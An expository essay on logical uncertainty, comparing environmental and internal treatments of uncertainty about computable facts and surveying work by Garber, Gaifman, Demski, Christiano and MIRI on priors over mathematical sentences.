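# Logical Uncertainty as a Feature of the World or a State of the Reasoner, and MIRI's Approach

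## What logical uncertainty is and why probability theory rules it out

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, caused by a lack of computation rather than a lack of data. Someone who has read a computer program line by line but still cannot tell what it will print is logically uncertain, as is a mathematician with a strong hunch about an unproved conjecture. Philosophers and statisticians have been concerned with this problem for decades. Much of the recent formal work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. MIRI took up the subject because it expects very capable AI systems to reason about programs they cannot check in full, including improved versions of themselves.

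The usual illustration of logical uncertainty is a black box with one input chute and two output chutes. Soares and Fallenstein describe it in MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), and open their 2015 paper, *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, with the same box. The box contains a Rube Goldberg machine, an elaborate contraption of the kind where a ball tips a lever that lights a candle that burns through a string. A ball put into the box drops out of the top or bottom output chute some time later.

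A person facing the box may not know which machine it contains. This is environmental uncertainty (many writers say "empirical"), and removing it requires looking inside the box, not just thinking. Now suppose the person has looked inside, studied every lever and string, and understands exactly how the machine works. They may still not know where the ball will come out, because working that out takes more computation than they can do. They are missing a logical fact, one that the machine's description and the rules governing it already determine.

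Poker involves both environmental and logical uncertainty. Not knowing which cards the opponent holds is environmental uncertainty. If a player saw those cards and knew the rules perfectly, they could still be logically uncertain about which hands the opponent can make from them, because they hadn't had time to work through the combinations.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the same distinction with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. One observer knows the algorithm but is unsure of the output because the input was set by a coin toss they didn't see. Another knows the computer is calculating whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, but doesn't know the answer. Both might say "fifty-fifty" and accept the same bets, but the first has to look at the coin to learn more, while the second can make progress by reasoning without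 any new observations. Most real reasoners are unsure both how the world is and what that implies.

People in the second position often give sensible numbers. If someone demands a quick probability for a mathematical claim, and a quarter of similar claims have turned out to be true, an answer near 0.25 seems right, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, but standard probability theory forbids it.

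### Why a known program leaves no room for doubt

To see why takes four pieces of machinery, two from probability and two from logic.

A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner gives to the hypotheses before seeing the evidence. For the box, it might be one half on machine A and one half on machine B. Conditioning is the rule for updating those probabilities on the evidence. The reasoner discards the possibilities that the evidence contradicts and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. Bayes' theorem gives the arithmetic, P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e), where h is a hypothesis, e is the evidence, and P(e | h) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

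A formal proof is a finite list of sentences in a precise language, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule. A machine can check a proof without understanding it. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, covering addition, multiplication and proof by induction. Although these axioms are about numbers, Soares and Fallenstein note that one can write a sentence in the language of Peano arithmetic that is true if and only if the ball leaves by the top chute.

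Let T be a theory containing the axioms of arithmetic and the full text of some program, and suppose T proves a sentence φ. Then φ holds in every consistent scenario in which T holds. Probability is distributed over consistent scenarios, so all the probability assigned to T is also assigned to φ, and P(φ | T) = 1. If the program finishes, a step-by-step record of its run amounts to a proof of its output. So T proves the true claim about the output and refutes all the others, and anyone certain of T must give the true claim probability 1 and the others 0. This applies even if the reasoner hasn't found the proof, because "T proves φ" means only that a proof exists.

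*Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, gives a shorter version of the argument. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then A is at most as probable as B. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If φ is true, then "1+1=2" implies it, because any statement implies a mathematical truth, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of φ as of "1+1=2". If φ is false, the same reasoning applies to its negation. The paper traces recognition of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

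Probability theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner is certain of every logical consequence of whatever it is certain of. A coherent distribution is an assignment of probabilities to sentences that obeys the probability axioms and gives every theorem probability 1. Coherence still allows some uncertainty about mathematics. Kurt Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, neither proves nor refutes certain sentences, and a coherent distribution may give one of those a probability of 0.3. It cannot give such a probability to a claim about the exit chute or the digit of pi, because those answers can be computed.

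A classic argument for obeying the probability axioms also counts against dropping the requirement and keeping the rest. The argument uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the reasoner but together guarantee a loss. Suppose a reasoner will pay 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the ball leaves by the top chute. An opponent who has traced the machine and knows that the ball comes out at the bottom can sell the reasoner such tickets, and the loss follows from the machine's description alone. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with observing that a bookmaker needs only one logical fact the reasoner lacks. Complete immunity from Dutch books therefore requires logical omniscience.

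*Does Probability Theory Require Deductive or Merely Boolean Omniscience?*, an online discussion post, raises the possibility that the axioms require certainty only about truths of the form "S or not S", which hold because of how "and", "or" and "not" work. A reasoner could then use probabilities in poker without first giving Fermat's Last Theorem probability 1. On this reading, "the digit is a 7" is an indivisible unit that can take any probability, and the derivation's step from "1+1=2" to φ no longer follows. But the axioms would also let a reasoner stay at 50% on "2+2=5" forever, so any constraints on probabilities for arithmetic would have to come from elsewhere. Even the weaker requirement is hard for a limited reasoner to meet, because no one knows a fast general method for recognising long Boolean truths. Some of the other answers philosophers have offered to the problem of omniscience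 start from roughly the same idea.

Logical uncertainty also interferes with empirical reasoning. Bloom and Demski observe in *Logical Uncertainty* that evaluating the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis requires knowing what the hypothesis implies. Suppose machines A and B from the earlier example each have probability one half, A always sends the ball to the top, and B ends in a coin toss. If the ball comes out at the top, Bayes' theorem raises the probability of A to two thirds. But a reasoner who can't trace A's mechanism has no value for P(top | A). If it uses one half instead, the probability of A stays at one half, and the reasoner learns nothing from an informative experiment. Its uncertainty about which machine is in the box is environmental, but its logical uncertainty about what A does prevents it from updating correctly.

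*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the mismatch by comparing probability to a scale and logic to a tree. The weights on the scale are possible worlds, and an observation removes some of them. The tree grows from a seed of axioms, and for any real reasoner it never finishes growing. Someone who doesn't know the consequences of a hypothesis doesn't know which side of the scale to put its weight on.

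### Impossible possibilities

The natural repair is to let the reasoner consider impossible worlds too. If it gives the top and bottom chutes a 50% chance each, one of the two outcomes it is weighing cannot happen, because the machine is deterministic. The same problem arises with a program that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (an open conjecture about prime numbers) that is shorter than a googol (10^100) symbols. A reasonable person thinks the program might find one and might not, but one of those results contradicts the laws of arithmetic.

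Soares and Fallenstein call these "impossible possibilities." They ask what exactly impossible possibilities are and, given some way of reasoning about them, what prior one should put on them.

The first question is serious because of the principle of explosion, the rule of classical logic that a contradiction implies every statement. Bloom and Demski illustrate the problem with a reasoner who gives probability one half to the googolth digit of pi being odd. Let Q be whichever of the statements "the digit is odd" and "the digit is even" is false. Because Q is a false mathematical statement, it implies everything, including that the reasoner will win a billion dollars on a bet about the digit. Q also has probability one half, so the bet must be worth at least five hundred million dollars, which is absurd.

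The standard answer in the literature, which goes back to the logician Haim Gaifman in 1964, takes a possibility to be a complete and consistent theory, which assigns true or false to every sentence of the language without contradiction. Coherent distributions are exactly the probability distributions over such theories. But once a reasoner has accepted arithmetic and the description of the machine, the ball leaves by the same chute in every theory that remains, so there is no possibility in which it leaves by the other. Soares and Fallenstein therefore suggest that, for limited reasoners, a possibility can be any assignment of truth values that looks consistent so far, provided the reasoner discards it as soon as a contradiction turns up. "Top" and "bottom" then both remain possible until somebody traces the mechanism. The billion-dollar argument no longer works either, because the reasoner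 can't derive the billion from "odd" without first proving that the digit is even, and at that point it would discard "odd".

A prior should not give every open sentence 50%. With no efficient way to guess late digits of pi, a reasoner should give "this digit is a 7" about 10%, and the same to each of the nine other claims about that digit, since exactly one of the ten is true. Assigning similarly sensible probabilities across all of arithmetic at once is much harder, and in 2014 Soares and Fallenstein found none of the existing proposals fully satisfactory. In the abstract of their 2015 paper, which MIRI's *New report* of January 2015 reproduces, they wrote more bluntly that no satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty yet existed.

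### Alexei, Emmy and AIXI

A theory of rational belief can idealise away many human limits, such as poor memory, so why does this one matter more? Demski and Garrabrant answer this using two characters.

Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He is not in the game, so he never has to think about himself. He is also clever enough to hold in his head, in full, every game he might be playing. He may be uncertain about which game he is playing, but never about what a given game would do in response to a given input.

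Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she is part of her environment and made of the same stuff as the rest of it. Because she is smaller than her world, she cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it, let alone one for each way the world might be. Which action she takes is also a fact about the environment she is reasoning about.

The mathematical version of Alexei is AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI begins with every computable environment, meaning every world that some computer program could simulate, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. At each step it keeps the environments that agree with everything it has observed. For each possible action, it calculates the reward that would follow in each remaining environment if it kept choosing well, and it takes the action with the highest weighted average reward. Because it has unlimited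 computing power, it can find the exact consequences of each hypothesis, so it is uncertain only about which program is its actual environment. AIXI itself is not computable, so it could not be part of any of the computable environments it considers.

Emmy could know which program is running and still not know what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows the true physics and initial conditions of its universe but can work out what follows only very roughly. Such an agent would have no environmental uncertainty, since it knows which universe it inhabits, but it would have an enormous amount of logical uncertainty. More memory or a faster processor would help a little, but an agent inside its world is always smaller than that world. For embedded agents, at least, logical omniscience is therefore a worse idealisation than a frictionless plane, because it removes the situation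 the theory was supposed to describe.

### Two ways to model the unknown fact

Probability theory already has a well-developed account of environmental uncertainty, so a natural question is whether we can model logical uncertainty the same way.

The environmental treatment models a logical fact as an unknown feature of the world, with a prior that the reasoner updates on observations such as proofs or program runs. For the open box, the exit chute becomes a hidden variable with probability one half on each value, and the reasoner learns from finishing the calculation instead of from lifting the lid. Paul Christiano partly developed this idea in a technical report for MIRI. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), he treats mathematical theories as hidden structure behind physical observations, much as a physicist treats a field that nobody sees directly.

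The internal treatment models uncertainty about a logical fact as a state of the reasoner's own unfinished computation, which changes as the reasoner thinks. For example, the computation might assign 50% to the top chute after a thousand steps and 90% after a million, with no new information from outside and perhaps no proof. It need not get from one number to the other by conditioning. The numbers also need not measure shares of possible worlds, so a defender of this treatment must explain in some other way what makes a number a good one.

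The two views can yield the same numbers for the box. They differ on what one can have a prior about, what counts as evidence, and whether the reasoner's own calculating belongs inside the model. The last difference clearly matters when the unknown computation is the reasoner itself, as it is for Emmy when she wonders what she will do.

Few authors place themselves in one of these two camps, and a single proposal can combine both views. For example, Christiano's algorithm updates its probabilities on observations, as in the environmental view. But he regards its main technical difficulty as how far to relax logical consistency for a bounded reasoner, which is a question about how the reasoner works internally.

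## Whether a digit of pi differs from a coin in a box

One ticket pays a dollar if the googolth digit of pi is odd. Another pays a dollar if a coin, already tossed and lying in a closed box, shows heads. Most people would pay up to fifty cents for either. If the two bets are alike in every way that matters, the environmental treatment should apply to mathematics with little change.

The case for treating them alike is strong. Each bet has one true answer, which was already fixed when the bettor bought the ticket, so 0.5 describes what the bettor knows and not any randomness left in the digit or the coin. Each bettor lacks some means of finding out. People sometimes object that enough computing power would settle the digit but not the coin, but a scanner that saw through the lid would likewise settle only the coin. The track records would also match, since someone who guessed the parity of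 many late digits, by any reasoning a person could actually carry out, would be right about half the time.

Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, called it absurd that Bayesian theory treats logical and empirical ignorance so differently. He thought that not knowing the least prime above one million (1,000,003) should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

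### The billion-dollar argument, with a coin

The billion-dollar argument that Bloom and Demski give against 0.5 also applies to the coin, so it doesn't set the digit apart. Let Q be the claim that the coin landed with its hidden face up. Q is false, and in classical logic an "if-then" sentence with a false "if" part is true, so "if Q, I win a billion dollars" is true. Since Q has probability one half, the argument implies that the coin ticket is also worth half a billion dollars, which nobody believes.

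The mistake comes from reading Q in two ways. Read as a description, Q says that the coin shows the face it isn't showing, which is a contradiction and has probability 0. Read as a name for a particular face, say tails, Q has probability one half, but then the bettor doesn't know that it is false and has no reason to think a billion dollars follows from it. "If tails, then a billion" is logically equivalent to "heads, or a billion", and the bettor gives that a probability of about one half, nearly all of it from heads. The probability of tails and the billion together stays practically zero. The same goes for "odd" and "even". The bettor knows that the two together would imply anything, but gives no probability to both being true.

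The digit still differs from the coin in what can be proved about it. If the digit is odd, arithmetic proves that it is odd, and therefore also proves "if the digit is even, I win a billion". A coherent distribution must give that theorem probability 1, so a reasoner who also gives "even" probability 0.5 must give winning the billion at least 0.5. There is no corresponding theorem about the coin landing tails. The argument therefore refutes a reasoner who is certain of every theorem and still unsure of the digit, but that combination was already impossible for the reasons given earlier. Against a bettor who hasn't found the proof, the argument has no more force than it has against someone betting on the coin.

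### Worlds, conditions and thinking

The usual distinction between the bets is that a consistent world exists for either face of the coin but for only one parity of the digit. Bloom and Demski concede that, given every air current and muscle movement, a coin that came up heads had no chance of coming up tails. People can still easily imagine tails because they don't know those details. A slightly harder push of the thumb gives a consistent world in which the coin lands tails and everything the bettor has seen stays the same. Nothing about the digit can be varied in this way, because the definition of pi determines it and the bettor knows the definition.

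Someone who thinks the bets are the same can call this an isolated demand for rigour. A person betting on the coin has only a vague idea of the world where it landed tails, and that is enough. The person betting on the digit can have a vague idea of an alternative too, such as a world where they misheard and the question was about the digit after the googolth. If "this digit of pi" must stay fixed across all the worlds one considers, then so must "this toss in this world", and the coin has no alternative outcomes either.

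This reply saves the number 0.5, though I doubt it saves the worlds, if the report's reader will forgive the plain verdict.

Someone could describe the world where the coin landed tails in unlimited detail without reaching a contradiction, but filling in the details of a world with the wrong digit means carrying out the calculation, which leads to a contradiction. This difference doesn't affect a single bet, because assigning one half each to odd and even obeys the probability rules on its own. It becomes a problem when the bettor wants to connect the digit to other claims.

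The conditional probability of A given B is the probability of A and B together, divided by the probability of B. For a coin, the probability of rain given heads is the share of heads-worlds in which it also rains. P = NP is the claim, so far neither proved nor disproved, that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If the trillionth digit of pi is even, there are no consistent worlds in which it is odd, so the formula gives zero divided by zero for the probability that P = NP given that the digit is odd.

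A bettor can ignore the condition only if the two claims are unrelated. The probability that 1 = 2, given that 7 = 11, depends on which rules of arithmetic the reasoner keeps while supposing something false. Ordinary arithmetic refutes the condition, so everything follows from it, including 1 = 2. But in arithmetic modulo 4, where numbers count as equal if they leave the same remainder on division by 4, 7 equals 11 and 1 still does not equal 2. Probability theory doesn't specify which rules to keep. The same problem arises when an agent asks what would follow if its own program returned a different output. Defenders of the comparison can fairly say that this is harder than betting on one digit, but the problem doesn't arise for the coin.

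Another difference is that the digit bettor gets evidence by reasoning, whereas the coin bettor can look at the evidence once and then reason about it for a week without the evidence changing. While working out what one lemma implies, the digit bettor may prove another that they never set out to examine, and should then update several other probabilities.

A reasoner can calculate the probability of A and B together by multiplying the probability of A by that of B given A, or the probability of B by that of A given B. Both routes must give the same number. But suppose A is the claim "I will calculate this by the route that starts with A". Choosing a route makes A true or false, so the reasoner gets a different answer depending on the route. Even if A counts as a claim about a physical event, the reasoner's own behaviour, and so belongs with the coin, the model has to include the reasoner's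 calculating, which someone betting on the coin could safely leave out. Of the three differences, this one most motivates the internal treatment.

### Is an uncomputed digit an unmade observation?

An anti-realist about mathematics can reject the contrast. On this view, mathematical truths exist only once someone has experienced them. The 98,765th digit of pi is like the 98,765th reading from a random number generator. Until someone computes the digit or takes the reading, there is nothing to be right or wrong about. All uncertainty is then uncertainty about future observations, and computing a digit is one way of making an observation.

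The obvious objection to anti-realism is that everyone who computes the 98,765th digit of pi without a mistake gets the same answer. It seems natural to explain that agreement by a fact about the digit. The anti-realist answers by separating two predictions. Before any calculation, the probability that the digit is zero is about one tenth. Two careful calculations will almost certainly agree, because such calculations have agreed so reliably in the past. The anti-realist accepts a shared reality behind the observations as a useful model for the second prediction, but thinks people are wrong to insist on it everywhere.

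That answer concedes more than necessary, because explaining the agreement doesn't require believing that numbers exist as objects. It only requires that every correct solution to the problem be the same, which the anti-realist accepts. The random number generator is also an awkward comparison, since an ordinary software generator has only one possible output once its starting value is set. Even intuitionists, who hold that mathematical truth depends on proof or construction, generally accept that the googolth digit is odd or even, because a known finite procedure would decide it.

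Even if the anti-realist is right, a bettor still needs to know how one computed result should change their expectations about results nobody has computed. Proofs connect these results far more tightly than physical laws connect coin tosses. Calling a calculation an observation does not define the conditional probabilities the bettor needs.

### A number that is probably prime

Treating a logical fact like a hidden coin sometimes works extremely well. Cryptographic software often needs a large prime number, and testing a candidate takes much less computation than proving it prime. Suppose the software draws a random odd number with 1,024 binary digits. By the prime number theorem, about one in ln N whole numbers near N is prime. For numbers of this size, ln N is about 710, and leaving out the even numbers doubles the share of primes to about one in 355. So the prior odds are about 354 to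 1 against the number being prime.

The observations come from the Miller-Rabin test. To test an odd number n, the software writes n − 1 as 2^s × d, where d is odd, and picks a random base a. It calculates the remainder when a^d is divided by n, then squares that remainder up to s − 1 times, taking the remainder again after each squaring. This produces a list of remainders. If n is prime, the list either starts with 1 or contains n − 1. Any other list proves that n is composite.

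For example, let n be 21 and the base be 2. Since 20 = 2^2 × 5, the list starts with the remainder when 2^5 = 32 is divided by 21, which is 11, and continues with the remainder of 11^2 = 121, which is 16. The list doesn't start with 1 and contains no 20, so 21 is composite. The test shows this without finding the factors 3 and 7.

A prime passes every round. An odd composite passes a round with a random base with probability at most 1/4, and for most composites the probability is much lower. By Bayes' theorem, each passed round multiplies the odds of composite to prime by the ratio of these two probabilities, so after k passed rounds the odds are at most about 354/4^k. This bound is about 1.4 after four rounds and 0.35 after five. After ten it is about 0.00034, which means the chance that the number is composite is at most roughly one in three thousand.

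This is ordinary Bayesian updating, with a logical fact in place of the coin. It depends on real randomness in two places. The software drew the number at random from a class in which mathematicians know the share of primes, which gives the prior, and it drew each base at random, so the limit of 1/4 holds for any composite. If a stranger supplies the number instead, a composite would still pass ten random rounds less than once in a million times. But calculating the probability that this number is prime also requires a prior, and the stranger may have chosen a composite on purpose. If the stranger also knows the bases in advance, they can build a composite that passes every round.

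Nobody drew the googolth digit's position at random, and nobody knows a quick randomized test that a correct claim about its parity always passes and a wrong one usually fails. The bettor can pretend that the position was drawn at random from a long stretch of digits, as most people probably do when they give a probability of 0.5 that the digit is odd. Even then, the 0.5 rests on the digits computed so far, because nobody has proved that half of pi's digits are odd in the long run.

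Assigning a probability to a named conjecture is harder still. P = NP belongs to many classes, such as famous conjectures, conjectures about computation and conjectures that have resisted decades of work, and the share that turned out to be true may differ from class to class. Checking individual cases of a conjecture isn't random sampling either, because mathematicians usually check the smallest cases and the conjecture covers infinitely many larger ones.

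### How philosophers relaxed omniscience

In the 1960s, the statistician Leonard Savage objected that a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking (1967), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, responds by making possibility personal, so that something is possible for a person if they don't know it to be false, whether or not logic rules it out.

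The change to the axioms looks small. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* states them for sentences, every logical truth has probability 1, and the probabilities of logically incompatible sentences add. A relaxed version would replace "logical truth" with "what the person actually knows without looking at the world". Garber argued that proposals of this kind bring the disputed notion of knowledge into the foundations and preserve too little of the mathematics.

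Garber cared about the problem because of an episode in the history of science. In 1915 Einstein supported general relativity by showing that it explained a slow drift in the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers had established more than half a century earlier. The philosopher Clark Glymour had pointed out that a Bayesian can't account for this support, because conditioning on something already certain changes nothing. Garber replied that Einstein's confidence rose because he discovered that the theory implied the drift. This was a logical fact, which a logically omniscient physicist would already have known. So assuming omniscience distorts the account of empirical science as well as of mathematics.

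He compared two models of such learning that correspond closely to the internal and environmental treatments. In the "evolving probability" model, a reasoner who learns that hypothesis h implies evidence e sets the probability of e given h to 1 and adjusts the other probabilities to fit as well as possible. Coherence is then a goal of inquiry, which the reasoner may not have reached. In the "conditionalization" model, "h implies e" is itself a sentence with a probability, and the reasoner conditions on it like any other evidence.

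Garber rejected evolving probability because it doesn't determine whether the probability of a hypothesis h should rise, fall or stay the same, and because it keeps separate rules for logical and empirical learning. It also fails in the case of Mercury. The drift in Mercury's orbit was already certain, so its probability given the theory was already 1, and the approach leaves the theory's probability unchanged.

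For conditionalization to work, "h implies e" must be able to have a probability below 1 without exposing the reasoner to a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that loses in every possible state of the world. An opponent who has peeked at the coin in the box can sell a bettor tickets that are bound to lose, but this is not a Dutch book, because the tickets would have paid if the coin had landed the other way. Garber changed what counts as a possible state. Instead of one complete language for all of science, he used a small language for the problem at hand, in which "h implies e" is an indivisible unit like "heads". The possible states are all the ways of marking the units true or false. Some of them mark a true implication false, and in those states a bettor who doubts it wins.

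He added one rule so that "implies" would behave like implication: P(A and B and "A implies B") = P(A and "A implies B"). This rule gives zero probability to states in which A is true, A implies B, and B is false. He then proved that almost every implication can still have a probability strictly between 0 and 1. In his numerical example, the old evidence e is certain, the new theory h has probability 0.4, "h implies e" has probability 0.4, and h and "h implies e" are both true with probability 0.3. Learning that h implies e raises the probability of h to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, so e now supports h.

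But the 0.3 is a free choice. If it were 0.05, the same discovery would lower h from 0.4 to 0.125, and all of Garber's rules would still be satisfied. The prior now has the indeterminacy he disliked in evolving probability. Garber allowed that someone would have to check the historical cases to see whether scientists' actual beliefs fitted the pattern. For the digit of pi, his rules stop the bettor from giving "arithmetic implies odd" and "arithmetic implies even" probabilities that add up to more than 1, but they don't make the two add up to 1 or favour one half for each.

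Garber reports a different complaint from Glymour, who held that the structural connection between theory and evidence is what matters, and that changes in degree of belief are at best a by-product of noticing it. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that Garber-style approaches in general cannot solve the problem of old evidence, which they were built to solve, and that a classically Bayesian answer was available all along. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* (2017) criticises extensions to hypotheses that make the old evidence likely without strictly implying it, and finds them either unsound or poorly motivated. These objections concern confirmation in science and do not affect Garber's more basic result that a reasoner can doubt an implication and still be coherent over a small enough language.

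In *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004), Haim Gaifman required a reasoner to respect only the logical connections that can be derived within a limited set of sentences. Enlarging the set makes the requirement stricter, so it can be tightened as the reasoner does more work.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, return to Savage's challenge and ask how a person's probabilities can represent learning from thinking or computing alone. They compare their proposal with two existing strategies. One loosens the requirement that probabilities cover every logical combination of the sentences under consideration, which is roughly what Garber and Gaifman do. The other comes from I. J. Good, who imagined a "statistician's stooge", an assistant who withholds part of the evidence. A statistician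 who is told only that the bet concerns some digit, and not which one, can coherently assign a probability of one half. This strategy gives up the principle that one should use all the evidence one has.

Seidenfeld and his co-authors suggest keeping the strict standard and measuring how far a person falls short of it. Their measure, the rate of incoherence, is the sure loss an opponent could force, relative to the stakes. If the googolth digit is even, a bettor who pays 50 cents for the dollar ticket on "odd" is sure to lose 50 cents, and one who has thought harder and will pay only 10 cents is sure to lose 10. Incoherence therefore comes in degrees, and thinking can reduce it. On this bet, though, the bettor can't work out their rate without computing the digit.

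## Priors that treat arithmetic as an unknown world

Garber allowed for doubt about implications by working in a small language built for one problem. The formal work MIRI first took up kept the whole language of arithmetic and aimed at a single prior over everything that might be true in it. In this approach, arithmetic takes the place of the world. The reasoner doesn't know which of many possible arithmetics is the actual one, and a proof is an observation that rules some out.

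In a reader discussion of the 2015 paper he wrote with Fallenstein, Soares imagined having one particular model of Peano arithmetic in mind, without being able to compute which one, and asked what the prior should be. A model is a structure in which all the axioms hold. The ordinary whole numbers are one model, but the axioms also allow others with extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. In any given model, each sentence is either true or false, including sentences the axioms neither prove nor disprove. Soares added that he wasn't particularly convinced by the realism about mathematical truth that this picture suggests, and meant it mostly as a way of thinking.

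### Coherence over complete theories

A coherent distribution P gives every theorem probability 1, gives logically equivalent sentences the same probability, and satisfies P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B) for all sentences A and B. The familiar rules of probability follow from these conditions. If A is a theorem, the equation becomes P(B) + P(not B) = 1. If A implies B, then "A and B" is equivalent to A, so P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), which is at least P(A).

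A tree shows the link to complete theories. The whole probability starts at the root, and the tree branches on each sentence of the language in turn. At each sentence, the probability on a branch divides between a new branch where the sentence is true and one where it is false. The equation guarantees that the parts add up to the whole. An infinite path gives every sentence a truth value, so it is a complete theory. If a path contradicts itself, the contradiction appears after finitely many sentences, and the path gets no probability from there on. This is why Gaifman could identify coherent distributions with distributions over complete, consistent theories.

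In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and colleagues extended Gaifman's work to a richer logic, in which functions can take other functions as arguments. They wanted to start from a body of knowledge in which some sentences have probabilities below 1, and then find the probabilities of sentences that the knowledge neither proves nor refutes. Their priors are non-dogmatic, which roughly means that they don't rule out in advance any sentence that could be true. Among the distributions that fit the stated probabilities, they choose the one closest to the prior.

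These priors do not yet account for uncertainty about the googolth digit of pi, because a fully coherent reasoner who is certain of the axioms is also certain of the digit. Doubt about the digit can only come from a procedure that approaches the coherent distribution gradually and, at any moment, still includes some impossible theories. These proposals therefore mix the two treatments, with the ideal prior describing an unknown world and the approximation to it describing unfinished reasoning.

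### Drawing a theory at random

Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) considers using a general-purpose sequence predictor as a prior over sentences. This means numbering all the sentences, writing 1 for true or 0 for false, and having the predictor estimate the missing bits. The paper finds that such a predictor does not account for what the bits stand for. After the reasoner accepts A, the predictor still leaves some probability on "not A", and it treats the consequences of A like any other sentences.

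His own prior builds theories out of random sentences. It starts with a simple random grammar, which assembles a sentence by choosing each symbol with some fixed probability. To number a variable, for instance, the grammar picks each of the ten digits with probability 1/11 and stops with probability 1/11. Long sentences need more choices, so they are less likely. The procedure then runs as follows:

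1. Draw a sentence from the grammar. Keep it unless it contradicts itself.
2. Draw another. Keep it if it is consistent with everything kept so far, and otherwise discard it.
3. Repeat step 2 forever.

The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that it appears somewhere in the resulting list. The procedure eventually draws every theorem and keeps it, because a theorem cannot contradict a consistent list, so every theorem has probability 1. A refutable sentence never enters the list, so it has probability 0. If A is in the list and A implies B, then nothing that contradicts B can enter, so B eventually appears too. Demski uses this argument to prove that the prior is coherent.

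For example, suppose the grammar produces a conjecture C with probability 0.2, "not C" with probability 0.1, and a sentence D, which contradicts C, with probability 0.1, and that nothing else it produces bears on C. C gets into the theory only if the procedure draws it before the other two, so the procedure assigns C a probability of 0.2/0.4, or one half.

No program can run this process exactly, because no general method can tell whether a set of sentences is consistent, so Demski gives an approximation. To estimate the probability of A, a program draws sentences until it draws A or "not A". After each draw, it searches for a contradiction for time t and removes the latest sentence if it finds one. It records whether A or "not A" came up, increases t, and starts again with an empty list. Any contradiction can be found in finite time, so undetected ones become rare as t grows, and the share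 of runs that produce A approaches A's prior probability.

In the toy example, a program that hasn't found the conflict between C and D would sometimes draw D and then also accept C. Its estimate for C would be 1/2 + (1/4 × 2/3), or two thirds. Once its searches last long enough to find the conflict, new runs give an estimate of one half. The longer search changes the estimate without the program conditioning on anything.

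Demski thought this was a better model of mathematicians than omniscience. The French scholar Marin Mersenne, for example, wrongly believed that 2^67 − 1 was prime. Together with his other beliefs about multiplication, this implied that 0 = 1, but he could still reason sensibly about other things. The approximation treats a statement whose proof is too long to find like any other open statement, and the statement's probability tends to rise as the program confirms individual cases.

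The probability that a property holds for every number need not rise to 1, however many cases the program confirms. The prior uses first-order logic, which allows theories in which a property holds for 0, 1, 2 and every other number one can name but fails for some extra object. Demski accepted that this result fits the logic but called it undesirable in other settings.

### What a good prior should do

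Christiano, Hahn and others tried to improve on this prior at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. In *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, Hahn describes a mathematician who can keep only a limited set of sentences in mind. As in Gaifman's 2004 proposal, only logical connections provable within that set constrain the probabilities, so the mathematician may doubt anything whose proof requires sentences outside the set.

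The group settled on four further requirements. A program should be able to compute the prior and quickly approximate the effect of learning a new axiom. As the set of sentences grows to cover the whole language, the probabilities should approach a coherent limit that doesn't depend on the order in which sentences were added. A sentence of length n should get a probability of at least 2^−n unless coherence forces it to 0. And if the reasoner learns that 90% of a series of claims are true, each claim in the series should get a probability of about 0.9 unless logical constraints require a different value.

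Demski's prior fails the 90% requirement, as Christiano first noticed. Take 10^100 logically unrelated claims, and suppose the reasoner learns only that exactly 90% of them are true. Demski's procedure in effect tosses a fair coin for each claim until it has used up the 10^99 false ones. This takes about 2 × 10^99 tosses, after which it has to accept all the remaining claims. If it reached the claims in a random order, each would still have a 0.9 chance of being true. But it tends to reach claims with short names first, while it is still tossing the coin, so claim number 1 gets a probability of about 0.5, as does a claim about an enormous number with a short formula.

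This is a serious fault in a theory of betting on digits, because almost any digit that people would think of betting on is in a distant position with a short name, such as "the googolth digit."

Hahn reports some possible repairs, none of them finished. The most promising was to change what the reasoner learns, from "90% of the claims are true" to "a claim drawn with the grammar's own weights is true with probability 90%". That requires a language that can describe the grammar's weights. Christiano suggested choosing the coherent distribution that maximises a measure similar to entropy, in which short sentences count for more. This spreads probability as evenly as the constraints allow. His 2014 report went on to offer a tractable algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences and updating them. According to MIRI's announcement, his view of mathematical theories as hidden structure also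 implies that realistic observations can bear on mathematics. For example, someone who sees a reliable calculator display a product learns something about multiplication from a physical event.

Soares and Fallenstein also listed desiderata for a prior in their 2015 paper. One reader objected that an ideal prior can have attractive properties that its computable approximations lack, so researchers should check for those properties in the whole algorithm. Soares agreed. He regarded the desiderata as a test for ideas worth pursuing, and expected researchers to develop the prior and its approximation together.

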